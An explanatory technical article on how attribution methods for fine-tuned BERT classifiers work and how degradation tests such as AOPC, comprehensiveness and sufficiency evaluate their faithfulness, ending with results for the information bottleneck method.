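# Testing attribution methods on BERT: do the maps reflect the model, and do they track its accuracy?

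## What is an attribution map, and what would make it correct?

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. After extra training on labelled examples, it can sort texts, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or rank them, as a search engine does. An attribution map is meant to show which words of a text led to one such decision. It gives every word a score, and people usually view it as a heat map, with high-scoring words in a stronger colour. There are dozens of methods for making these maps, and they often disagree about the same sentence. Choosing between them is hard because nobody has an independent record of what the model used to reach its decision.

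### How BERT classifies a text

BERT takes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) added two special tokens that matter for attribution. [CLS] comes first in every input, and BERT uses the output at that position to classify the whole text. [SEP] separates two texts, such as a question and a passage, and in practice also ends the input.

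Each token enters the network as an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller "base" version of the model. Twelve stacked layers then rewrite these lists. In every layer, self-attention adds information from the other tokens, on both sides, to each token's list, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. By the top layer, the list at the position of "film" contains information from the whole sentence, and this mixing is a large part of why attribution is difficult.

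Training has two stages. In pre-training, BERT learns from books and Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, mainly by guessing tokens that the training program has hidden. In fine-tuning, a developer adds one small output layer and trains the whole network, all 110 million parameters of it, on labelled examples of a single task. The output layer takes the final list at [CLS], call it $C$, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class. A function called softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

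$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

So a review goes in, and one probability per class comes out. An attribution map is an explanation of one of those probabilities.

BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, but people still use it. According to *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025), encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once and do not generate new text, make up the majority of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the original BERT is among the most popular. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced a modernised successor, also describes continued use in classification and search. BERT is also convenient to experiment on. Devlin and colleagues say that any of their fine-tuning results can be reproduced in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips, so a researcher can feasibly train twenty copies of a classifier.

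Work from this year reflects that. Mihaila (2026) ran all experiments in *Learning to Explain* on BERT-base, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses BERT to compare explanations built from single tokens with those built from pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans. The field has also moved on to models that generate text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) covers two families of these models, Llama and Mistral. Unlike a BERT classifier, a model doing open-ended generation has no single output to explain, so that evaluation takes a new measurement every five generated tokens and averages the results.

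### A map of one review

A fine-tuned BERT might give the review "Spielberg delivers a moving film" a 0.97 probability of being positive. Here are two maps, with invented scores, that attribution methods might produce for that prediction.

| Token | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Spielberg | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| delivers | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| moving | 0.68 | 0.15 |
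| film | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| [SEP] | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A map always belongs to a target class, here "positive". Many methods can also give a token a negative score, which means that the token counted against that class. The target is often the class that the model predicted, but *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used the correct label when it compared maps with human annotations. When the model gets a review wrong, the maps for the predicted and correct labels explain two different numbers, so they need not look alike.

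### Where the scores come from

Among gradient methods, the plain gradient, often called saliency, measures how fast the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that this measures sensitivity rather than contribution, because a model can be sensitive to changes at a position even when the current word there contributed little. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding to estimate the contribution.

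Both versions share a weakness called saturation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a small example with one input, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, so the input is plainly responsible for the output. But the curve has flattened out by the time it reaches $x = 1$, and the gradient there is only about 0.034. Integrated gradients (IG) deals with this by adding up gradients along the whole way from a blank input, the baseline, to the real one. With $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, $b_i$ for its baseline and $m$ steps along the path, the score is

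$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

In the example, IG recovers the full 0.993. With enough steps, the scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on the baseline. For text, the baseline may be a row of zero vectors or of the placeholder tokens used in BERT's pre-training.

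Perturbation methods change the input and measure the change in the output. Occlusion blanks out one token at a time. If the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.55 without "moving", then "moving" scores 0.42. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n+1$ runs of the model. Occlusion misses redundant words, because if either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing and both score zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging the effect of adding a token over every order in which the tokens could be added. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, over a million for a sentence of twenty, so in practice programs sample some of the orders at random.

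*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also deletes words, but many at once and at random. LIME records the model's output on each altered copy, then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can use. Its coefficients are the map. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier.

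Attention-based methods compute the map from the attention weights. The simplest averages the weights in the last layer, while attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to trace information up from the input. Bastings and Filippova object that an attention weight describes one point in the computation, where each token's representation may already contain information from its neighbours. A high weight on the position of "film" may therefore reflect information that came from "moving". They see no good reason to prefer attention when other methods account for the whole computation from input to output.

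Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network to the input tokens. At each layer, fixed rules divide the score among that layer's inputs, keeping the total the same.

Many newer methods combine several signals. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), for example, uses internal activations, gradients and attention weights from all layers. Information bottlenecks for attribution (IBA) instead adds noise inside the model and scores tokens by how much of their information must survive to preserve the prediction.

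Several of these methods do not give one score per token to begin with. The gradient for "moving" is a list of 768 numbers, one for each dimension of its embedding, and something has to reduce that list to a single figure. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, set out the two usual ways. With $u_{jk}$ for the score of dimension $k$ of token $j$, and $d$ for the number of dimensions, they are the mean and the L2 norm:

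$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{jk}^2}$$

A plain sum is the third option, and it ranks tokens exactly as the mean does, because every token has the same number of dimensions. The L2 norm can rank them differently. Suppose one token has the scores 3, −3 and 0, and another has 1, 1 and 1. The sum ranks the second token first, by 3 to 0, but the L2 norm ranks the first token first, by about 4.2 to 1.7. The L2 norm also discards the sign, so a word that counted against the target class looks the same as a word that counted for it. The choice of how to combine the scores can change a method's test results considerably.

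Attribution methods involve many choices, so their maps can disagree. Atanasova and colleagues show maps of a single tweet from several methods, for the same BERT-type model, and some of the maps contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

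### Faithful or merely convincing

Most readers would prefer Map A, because "moving" is a reason to call a review positive and a director's name is not. But their preference is not evidence of how BERT reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

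A real classifier has relied on a director's name. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier on film reviews and found "spielberg" among the words that pushed it most strongly towards "positive", because Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews. The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal pushed it towards "negative" more strongly than the word "failure" did. For that classifier, Map B would be the faithful map and Map A the plausible one. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes review data in which "film" went with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. A classifier labelled "Really good movie" as negative because of "movie", a word no annotator would mark as a reason for either label.

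Both of those classifiers were simple linear models with one weight per word, so the researchers could look the weights up. For networks like BERT, the evidence has to be less direct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that in a fine-tuned transformer, the type of network BERT is, "Spielberg" sits close to words that actually express praise. Such models therefore probably learn the same shortcut, though closeness between two words inside a network does not prove that a given prediction depended on it.

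An implausible map can be useful because it can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Someone who rejected maps that didn't look sensible could miss this problem and keep the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. The training data supported the map, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

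A map that is plausible but unfaithful does more harm, because readers see no reason to question it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the real basis for the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, treating the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue because an interpretation can convince people whether or not it is faithful.

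Mihaila defends plausibility as a measure, arguing that tests of faithfulness have serious faults of their own and that in high-stakes uses an explanation has to make sense to people. Mihaila trained a small network to turn BERT's last-layer attention weights into token scores that match human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. For two of the three datasets, a language model supplied the training marks and people annotated the test sets. The network's maps overlapped with the annotators' marks more than those of any rival method. On a grammar task the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.468, against 0.356 for the best competitor.

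Agreement with annotators is not evidence about BERT, even though the complaint about faithfulness tests is fair. The annotators never saw the model. They marked the words that justify the label to a person, and a network trained on their marks learns to find such words. It may highlight "moving" in the Spielberg review even when the classifier relied on the name. Mihaila also trained and tested only on examples that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves out the cases where a developer most needs an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-provided labels because a faithfulness evaluation has to work on wrong predictions too, and no human rationale exists for a wrong answer.

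### Why there is no answer key

Human judges cannot determine whether a map is correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to do this, they would not need the maps.

Anyone can inspect the network's 110 million parameters and retrace its arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide credit among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. IG gives each input half the credit if both are 0 in the baseline, but gives all of it to the second if the first is already 1 in the baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines. Words often interact in a similar way. In "not bad", neither word is praise by itself, so any split of the credit is partly a convention. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable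 requirements.

Testing whether a map is correct therefore requires a definition of correctness, and the definitions are still loose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds that most work either describes faithfulness informally or equates it with the result of a particular test. It proposes that the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and that the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT has trouble with the second condition because it was fine-tuned on whole sentences, not on sentences with missing words. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not. They expect every method to fail somewhere, because any explanation simpler than the model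 loses something.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. An experimenter can check the consequences of that claim. If Map B is right, deleting "Spielberg" should lower the positive class's score more than deleting "delivers" does.

Such checks have to rule out the possibility that a map looks good because it shows which words stand out in the text, whatever the model has learned, rather than which words the model used. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised this possibility for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared the output of several attribution methods with that of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, and some of the pictures were strikingly similar. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird in an attribution map would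 credit the classifier with having recognised the bird.

Some words in a text are conspicuous in much the same way as outlines in an image. Someone with a printed list of emotive adjectives could pick out "moving" in a review without using a network. An attribution method could do something similar by accident. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so a token with large numbers in its embedding can get a high score even where the gradient carries little information. For an accurate classifier and an ordinary review, "moving" should be at the top of the map whether the map reflects the network or only the conspicuous words. These two possibilities lead to different maps only when the network has learned something a reader would not expect, or when an experimenter swaps the network and keeps the text the same.

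## How does removing the highlighted words test a map?

The degradation test checks, over a whole test set, whether removing the tokens that a map ranks highest lowers the model's output more than removing others does. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, ran it on fine-tuned BERT models in these steps:

1. Pick a target class for each text and use the attribution method to score every token.
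2. Sort the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Remove the top $k$ tokens.
4. Run the original model on the remaining text and record the probability of the target class.
5. Increase $k$ and repeat until no tokens are left, then average the probabilities at each step over all the texts.

The averages form a curve, and a steep fall at the beginning counts in the method's favour. Nobody retrains the model between steps, because a retrained model could learn to use the remaining words and would no longer be the model the map explains. The scores usually stay fixed as well. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), an early application to text, computed them once, on the intact documents. A word that becomes important only after another word is removed therefore keeps its original place in the order.

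Even an empty text gets some probability for the target class, so Jiang and colleagues rescale the curve. With $\bar p$ for the average probability at a given step, $o$ for the average on intact texts, and $m$ for the lowest value that any of the compared methods reaches on fully degraded texts, they plot

$$d = \frac{\bar p - m}{o - m}$$

which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. This makes curves from different models easier to compare.

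### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, BERT gives a review (not the Spielberg one) a 0.92 probability of being positive. An experimenter removes three tokens, one at a time, in the order given by map A, then repeats this with map B's order and with a random order.

| Tokens removed | Map A | Map B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
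| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The usual way to turn such a column into one number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average fall over the removal steps. Write $p(x)$ for the target class's probability on the full text, $x^{(k)}$ for the text after step $k$, and $K$ for the number of steps. Then

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p(x) - p(x^{(k)})\right]$$

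and a second average, over all the test texts, gives the score of the method. For map A the falls are 0.32, 0.57 and 0.72, so the AOPC is about 0.54. For map B they are 0.04, 0.12 and 0.52, which average about 0.23.

Map B scores 0.23, barely better than the 0.22 from removing words in random order. Removing almost any words from a review takes away some of the model's evidence, and the random baseline shows how much of the fall would occur without a map.

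One random order is not a reliable baseline for one review, because it may happen to remove the most important word first. Researchers average over many texts and usually over several random orders. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) averaged ten random runs in *ERASER*, a set of seven datasets with human rationales. On the five datasets where their classifier was built on BERT, random removal lowered the predicted class's probability by between 0.03 and 0.08 on average. Whether a method that lowers it by 0.08 does better than random removal therefore depends on the dataset.

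### From photographs to sentences

The AOPC comes from image classification. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) divided photographs into 9-by-9-pixel squares and replaced them with random colours, starting with the square the heat map ranked highest. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and ran the procedure on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They repeated it ten times to reduce the effect of chance in the replacement colours.

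On one collection of photographs, maps made from plain gradients did worse than the random-order baseline. Samek and colleagues attributed this to unreliable gradients, because the photographs differed from the ones the classifier had learned from.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) adapted the test to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics, and they "deleted" a word by setting its embedding to zero. They ran the test on the 4,963 posts with at least 100 tokens and measured the classifier's accuracy instead of the probability of a class. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) applied the same procedure to a network that classified the sentiment of sentences. Both papers predate BERT, but the test needed no changes for BERT because it requires only a ranking of the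 tokens and a model that can be rerun.

It remains in common use. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) call the AOPC a standard metric for approximating faithfulness, although they have serious objections to how researchers compare its values.

### Removing from the top or from the bottom

Samek and colleagues called their order "most relevant first". An experimenter can also remove the least relevant tokens first. With a good map, the probability then stays high for as long as possible, because the first tokens removed are supposed to be the ones the prediction didn't depend on.

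In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) take up an argument from Ancona and colleagues (2017) to explain why the top-down order is not enough. Neural networks can react strongly to small changes in their input, so a method can do well from the top by finding the spots where a change disrupts the network fastest, whether or not those spots contain meaningful information. Removal from the bottom instead rewards finding a part of the input that is sufficient for the classification.

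Top-down removal also lowers a map's score for ranking a redundant word too low, while bottom-up removal does not. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for a confident positive prediction. A map ranks "superb" first, "film" second and "wonderful" third. Removing words from the top barely changes the probability until "wonderful" is removed, so the map scores badly at the first two steps. Removing words from the bottom leaves "superb" until last, so the probability stays high almost to the end.

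Schulz and colleagues measure the area between the two curves, after rescaling the probabilities so that 1 is the model's performance on intact images and 0 is its output on fully degraded ones. A random ranking scores about zero, since on average it makes no difference which end of a random list is removed first.

The meaning of a low score depends on the method. If scores can be negative, the lowest-scoring tokens are those that counted against the target class, and removing them should raise its probability. If the method discards the sign, as the L2 norm does, the lowest-scoring tokens are those with little influence. Arras and colleagues found this difference when they took posts that the classifier had got wrong and removed the words with the lowest scores for the correct topic. Accuracy rose when they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives signed scores. When they used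 squared gradients, which are never negative, removing the lowest-scoring words had less effect than removing random words.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds

DeYoung and colleagues split the idea into two measures, now common in work on text. Let $r$ be the set of top-ranked tokens, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $p$ the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full text:

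$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after removing the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. The name is confusing because a high sufficiency score means the tokens were insufficient. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after the top-ranked tokens were removed.

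Both measures require choosing how many tokens to put in $r$. DeYoung and colleagues give two options. One is to use the average number of tokens that human annotators marked in that dataset. The other is to average each measure over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which gives its AOPC version. Their formula also includes a step zero, where no tokens have been removed and the fall is zero, so it divides by six rather than five. The same convention would reduce map A's 0.54 to 0.40. It doesn't change the order of methods within a study, but it does affect comparisons of figures across papers.

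Sufficiency needs its own random baseline. On DeYoung and colleagues' dataset of sentence pairs, whose inputs average only 16 tokens, keeping only random tokens lowered the probability by 0.487. Keeping only the tokens with the highest attention weights did worse, lowering it by 0.583.

Edin and colleagues describe sufficiency as the AOPC for removing tokens from the bottom of the ranking. The two descriptions agree at any single cut-off, since keeping the top 3 of 20 tokens is the same as removing the bottom 17. The averages can still differ because Edin and colleagues average over every step, while DeYoung and colleagues use only cut-offs that keep at most half of the text, so they never measure the effect of removing only a few low-ranked tokens.

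Log-odds is a top-down measure on a logarithmic scale. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, define it over $N$ texts as

$$\text{log-odds} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x_i^{(k)})}{p(x_i)}$$

A more negative score is better. After three removals in the invented example, map A scores −1.53, map B −0.83 and the random order −0.51. The logarithm measures proportional change, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.09 counts as much as one from 0.09 to 0.009. A few texts whose probability falls almost to zero can therefore dominate the average.

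The name "log-odds" is inexact, because Chen and colleagues' formula compares one class's probability before and after the removal, while log-odds ordinarily compare two classes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which Chen and colleagues cite for the measure, did compare two. It erased up to 20% of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, choosing those that most favoured, say, an 8 over a 3, and recorded the change in the log-odds between these two digits. For map A, if "positive" and "negative" are the only classes, that version gives a fall of 3.83 instead of 1.53.

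### Choices that change the result

"AOPC" does not always refer to the same quantity either. Chen and colleagues' version is the fall at a single cut-off, the top 20% of words in their main results, with no averaging over steps. *Contrast-CAT* measures the fall at nine cut-offs, from 10% to 90% of tokens, and then takes the area under the resulting curve. The choice of steps can decide whether a map appears to beat chance. Here is the invented example again, scored in several ways and assuming two classes:

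| Measure | Map A | Map B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after one token | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Fall after two tokens | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Fall after three tokens | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Average over the three steps | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Removals needed to change the label | 2 | 3 | more than 3 |

Map A does best in every comparison. Map B does worse than chance with one or two tokens removed, clearly better with three removed, and about the same on average. It also looks better than chance if we record only whether the predicted label changes, as accuracy curves do. Each result is correct, but a paper that reports only one of them can mislead readers about map B.

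Percentages raise a further problem because texts differ in length. The film reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' collection average 774 tokens, so the smallest step, 1%, removes about eight tokens. For a sentence pair of 16 tokens, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the result depends on how the program rounds.

The experimenter also has to decide what "remove" means. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses three procedures and averages their results:

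- cut the token out, which shortens the text;
- leave it in place but set the attention weights on it to zero, so that no information from it moves through the network;
- replace it with the mask token, the placeholder from BERT's pre-training.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that earlier evaluations had typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values. Deleting "not" from "not bad" puts "bad" next to whatever came before, while replacing it with a mask token leaves a gap that may itself affect the model's output.

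The choice can reverse a ranking. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) reports scores under both padding, where a blank filler token takes the word's place, and deletion. These are its AOPC scores, in percentage points, for three methods on sentences from film reviews with the top 10% of words removed:

| Method | Padding | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
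| Occlusion | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| LIME | 32.8 | 36.6 |
| L-Shapley (approximate Shapley values) | 31.9 | 38.8 |

Occlusion ranks first when words are replaced with padding and last when they are deleted. With a step size of 20%, LIME ranks first under both procedures, so the effect of the removal procedure depends on the step size. Chen and colleagues delete words to compute AOPC but replace them with padding to compute log-odds. When those two measures disagree about a method, the cause may be the removal procedure rather than the formula.

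The experimenter must also decide whether to remove BERT's special tokens, [CLS] and [SEP]. If [CLS] is removed, another token moves into first place and the output layer receives that token's vector instead, which fine-tuning did not prepare it for. The probability may then change sharply for reasons unrelated to the wording of the text, and a map that gives [CLS] a high score would do better on the test as a result. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping both special tokens in the input and leaving them out of the ranking. Jiang and colleagues do not specify in the main text of their paper whether they removed these tokens. Removing one word piece from a rare word causes a milder version of the problem, because the remaining fragment may look like a different word.

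The choice of target label matters whenever the model is wrong. Samek et al., DeYoung et al. and Chen et al. used the predicted label, while Arras et al. used the correct one. Suppose BERT gives a positive review only a 0.30 probability of being positive. However good the map is, the probability of the correct label can fall by at most 0.30 when words are removed, whereas the probability of the predicted label, "negative", could fall by up to 0.70. Averages over a test set therefore depend on how often the model is wrong and which label the experimenter chose.

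*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* took posts that the classifier had got wrong and removed the words that most supported the wrong topic, which raised accuracy.

Nearly all these measures use only the order of the tokens. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that two maps with the same top tokens get the same comprehensiveness even if one of them gives nearly all the credit to a single word. Their "soft" version blanks out a random part of every token's embedding, and more of it for tokens with higher scores, so the sizes of the scores affect the result.

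Zhao and Aletras then examined how often each measure scores a real map above a random one for the same text, using five attribution methods, four datasets, and BERT and two related models. Ordinary comprehensiveness, rescaled by the fall in probability for a blank input, scored the real map higher in only 39% of comparisons on average, and the soft version in 53%. For sufficiency, the figures were 35% and 46%. The formulas treat any rise in probability as no change, so some of the remaining comparisons may have been ties. Even so, a map's score on one text is very weak evidence, and the test is informative only as an average over many texts.

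### Methods that resemble the test

Occlusion is nearly the same procedure as the test. Chen and colleagues noticed that this simple method did surprisingly well, and even beat their own when they removed only a few words. They suspected that its way of picking words matched the measure. If occlusion and the test remove words in the same way, the match is exact at the first step. Occlusion ranks first the word whose removal lowers the probability most, so no other ranking can do better at that step.

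*Contrast-CAT* includes a deletion test in its method. It makes many candidate maps for each text, removes each map's top tokens one by one, discards the maps that produce small falls in probability, and averages the rest. Schulz and colleagues chose the settings of their image method, the original IBA, by searching for the best degradation score. Both choices are reasonable, since a good map should find words whose removal lowers the probability. But a high AOPC is less surprising from a method selected for it, and a different kind of test would be more informative.

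### What a fall in probability proves

People want to conclude from the test that the model relied on the highlighted tokens. Inferring this from a drop in probability requires several premises, and the test checks only the first two.

1. *The target class's probability fell when the tokens went.* The test measures this directly.

2. *It fell by more than it would have for the same number of random tokens.* The random baseline measures this, if the average covers enough texts and random orders.

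3. *The fall came from losing the information in those words, and not from damage to the sentence.* The test leaves this unchecked. Random removal damages sentences too, but not necessarily as badly. A map that ranks verbs highly, for example, may produce more broken sentences than a random order does.

4. *The model handles the shortened text in much the same way as the full one.* This is also unchecked. The map explains a prediction on the intact text, and everything the test records comes from altered texts. Zhao and Aletras think it unlikely that a model's predictions on the two rest on the same reasoning.

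5. *Each of the removed tokens contributed.* The test leaves this unchecked as well, because a fall belongs to the whole set of tokens. If a step removes eight, one of them may have caused all of it. Smaller steps help, but the effect of each removal still depends on what has already gone. One of Edin and colleagues' toy models adds 0.7 to its output only if two inputs are both present. Whichever goes first takes the whole 0.7 with it, and removing the other then changes nothing, although the model used both equally.

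6. *Tokens whose removal changed nothing played no part.* This premise supports the other half of a map, the claim that low-ranked words were unimportant, and the test does not establish it. Redundant words defeat it, as they do in occlusion. Bottom-up removal can show that the model did not need a word, which is weaker than showing that it did not use it.

7. *What holds for the method on average holds for this map.* The test doesn't check this either. A method can have an excellent AOPC over two thousand reviews and still give a wrong map for the one that a user is reading.

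Even if all seven premises hold, the test shows only that the highlighted tokens matter to the model, not how the method found them. An ordinary sentiment classifier uses emotive adjectives, so a ranking copied from a printed list of them, without looking at the model, would probably beat the random baseline comfortably.

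## How did the information bottleneck method do when it was tested on BERT?

Information bottlenecks for attribution (IBA) beat rival methods in most of the degradation tests that University of Waterloo researchers ran on BERT, often by a wide margin. They published two papers, one in 2020 on classifying texts and one in 2021 on ranking search results. Most of the evidence that the maps were right came from degradation tests, which remove words from the text, so the weaknesses of those tests also weaken the case for IBA.

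### How IBA scores a token

IBA adds noise partway through the network to identify which parts of the text must stay free of noise to preserve the prediction. Schulz and colleagues designed it for image classifiers, and Jiang and colleagues adapted it to BERT in the 2020 paper.

The experimenter picks one layer of the fine-tuned model and leaves the model's weights alone. In BERT-base, that layer's output, $X$, has 768 numbers for each token. IBA replaces it with a mixture of signal and noise:

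$$T = \mu \odot X + (1-\mu)\odot\epsilon$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as $X$, so that the next layer receives numbers of the usual size. Each number in $X$ has its own weight in $\mu$, where a weight of 1 leaves the number unchanged and a weight of 0 replaces it with noise.

An optimiser then adjusts the weights, for this one text, to minimise

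$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{KL}[P(T|X)\,\|\,Q(T)]\big]$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, so it grows when noise damages the prediction. The other term measures how much information about $X$ gets through, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that information more heavily.

Ideally the penalty would be the mutual information between $X$ and $T$, which is how much $T$ reveals about $X$. That calculation needs $P(T)$, the distribution of the mixture over all possible inputs, and there is no usable formula for it. Schulz and colleagues substitute $Q(T)$, a normal distribution with the mean and variance of $X$ that treats all dimensions as independent. The two quantities are related by

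$$I(X;T) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{KL}[P(T|X)\,\|\,Q(T)]\big] - D_{KL}[P(T)\,\|\,Q(T)]$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, so dropping the last term gives an upper bound on the information that gets through.

Both distributions in the penalty are normal, so the cost of each number has a simple form. For a number that lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean and has weight $\mu$, it is

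$$-\ln(1-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\mu)^2 + \mu^2 z^2 - 1\right]$$

A token's score is the sum of what each of its 768 numbers adds. A number replaced entirely by noise adds 0. At a weight of 0.5, a number one standard deviation from the mean adds 0.44, and a number three standard deviations away adds 1.44.

The optimiser starts with all the weights at 0.993, which adds almost no noise, and takes ten steps. Each step uses ten copies of the text with different noise, so one map requires 100 noisy runs of the model.

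The formula never produces negative scores, so IBA cannot mark a word as counting against the target class. In Schulz and colleagues' image experiments, inserting the bottleneck raised one network's accuracy from 76% to 98%, because the optimisation uses the correct label and can suppress evidence for other classes.

The formula also gives tokens with extreme values higher scores at the same noise level. If $\beta$ is too small, all the weights stay near their starting value, and the map mostly shows which tokens have large numbers in that layer. Jiang and colleagues observed this when $\beta$ was $10^{-6}$ or less, where the degradation curve resembled the curve for a map made from $X$ alone, with no bottleneck. Their main setting was $10^{-5}$, only ten times larger. The map made from $X$ alone would have been a useful comparison, but they left it out of their results table.

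Schulz and colleagues use the upper bound to guarantee that if a region scores zero, the network does not need it for its prediction. They add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. If a text contains redundant words such as "superb" and "wonderful", the optimiser can reduce the information passed through by keeping only one, and the map may then show the other as unimportant.

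### The 2020 tests on classifiers

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four datasets. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews in its test set, and AG News has 7,600 news articles to sort by topic. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI has two test sets of about 9,800 pairs each, one from the same genres as the training data ("matched") and one from different genres ("mismatched"). RTE is a similar task with only 277 pairs.

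The rivals were integrated gradients (IG), LIME and a random ranking. These are the average falls in the target class's probability after removing the top 11% of tokens:

| Dataset | IBA | IG | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
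| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

On IMDB, IBA's fall is two and a half times IG's and about twenty times the random baseline's. IBA is also clearly ahead on both MNLI sets.

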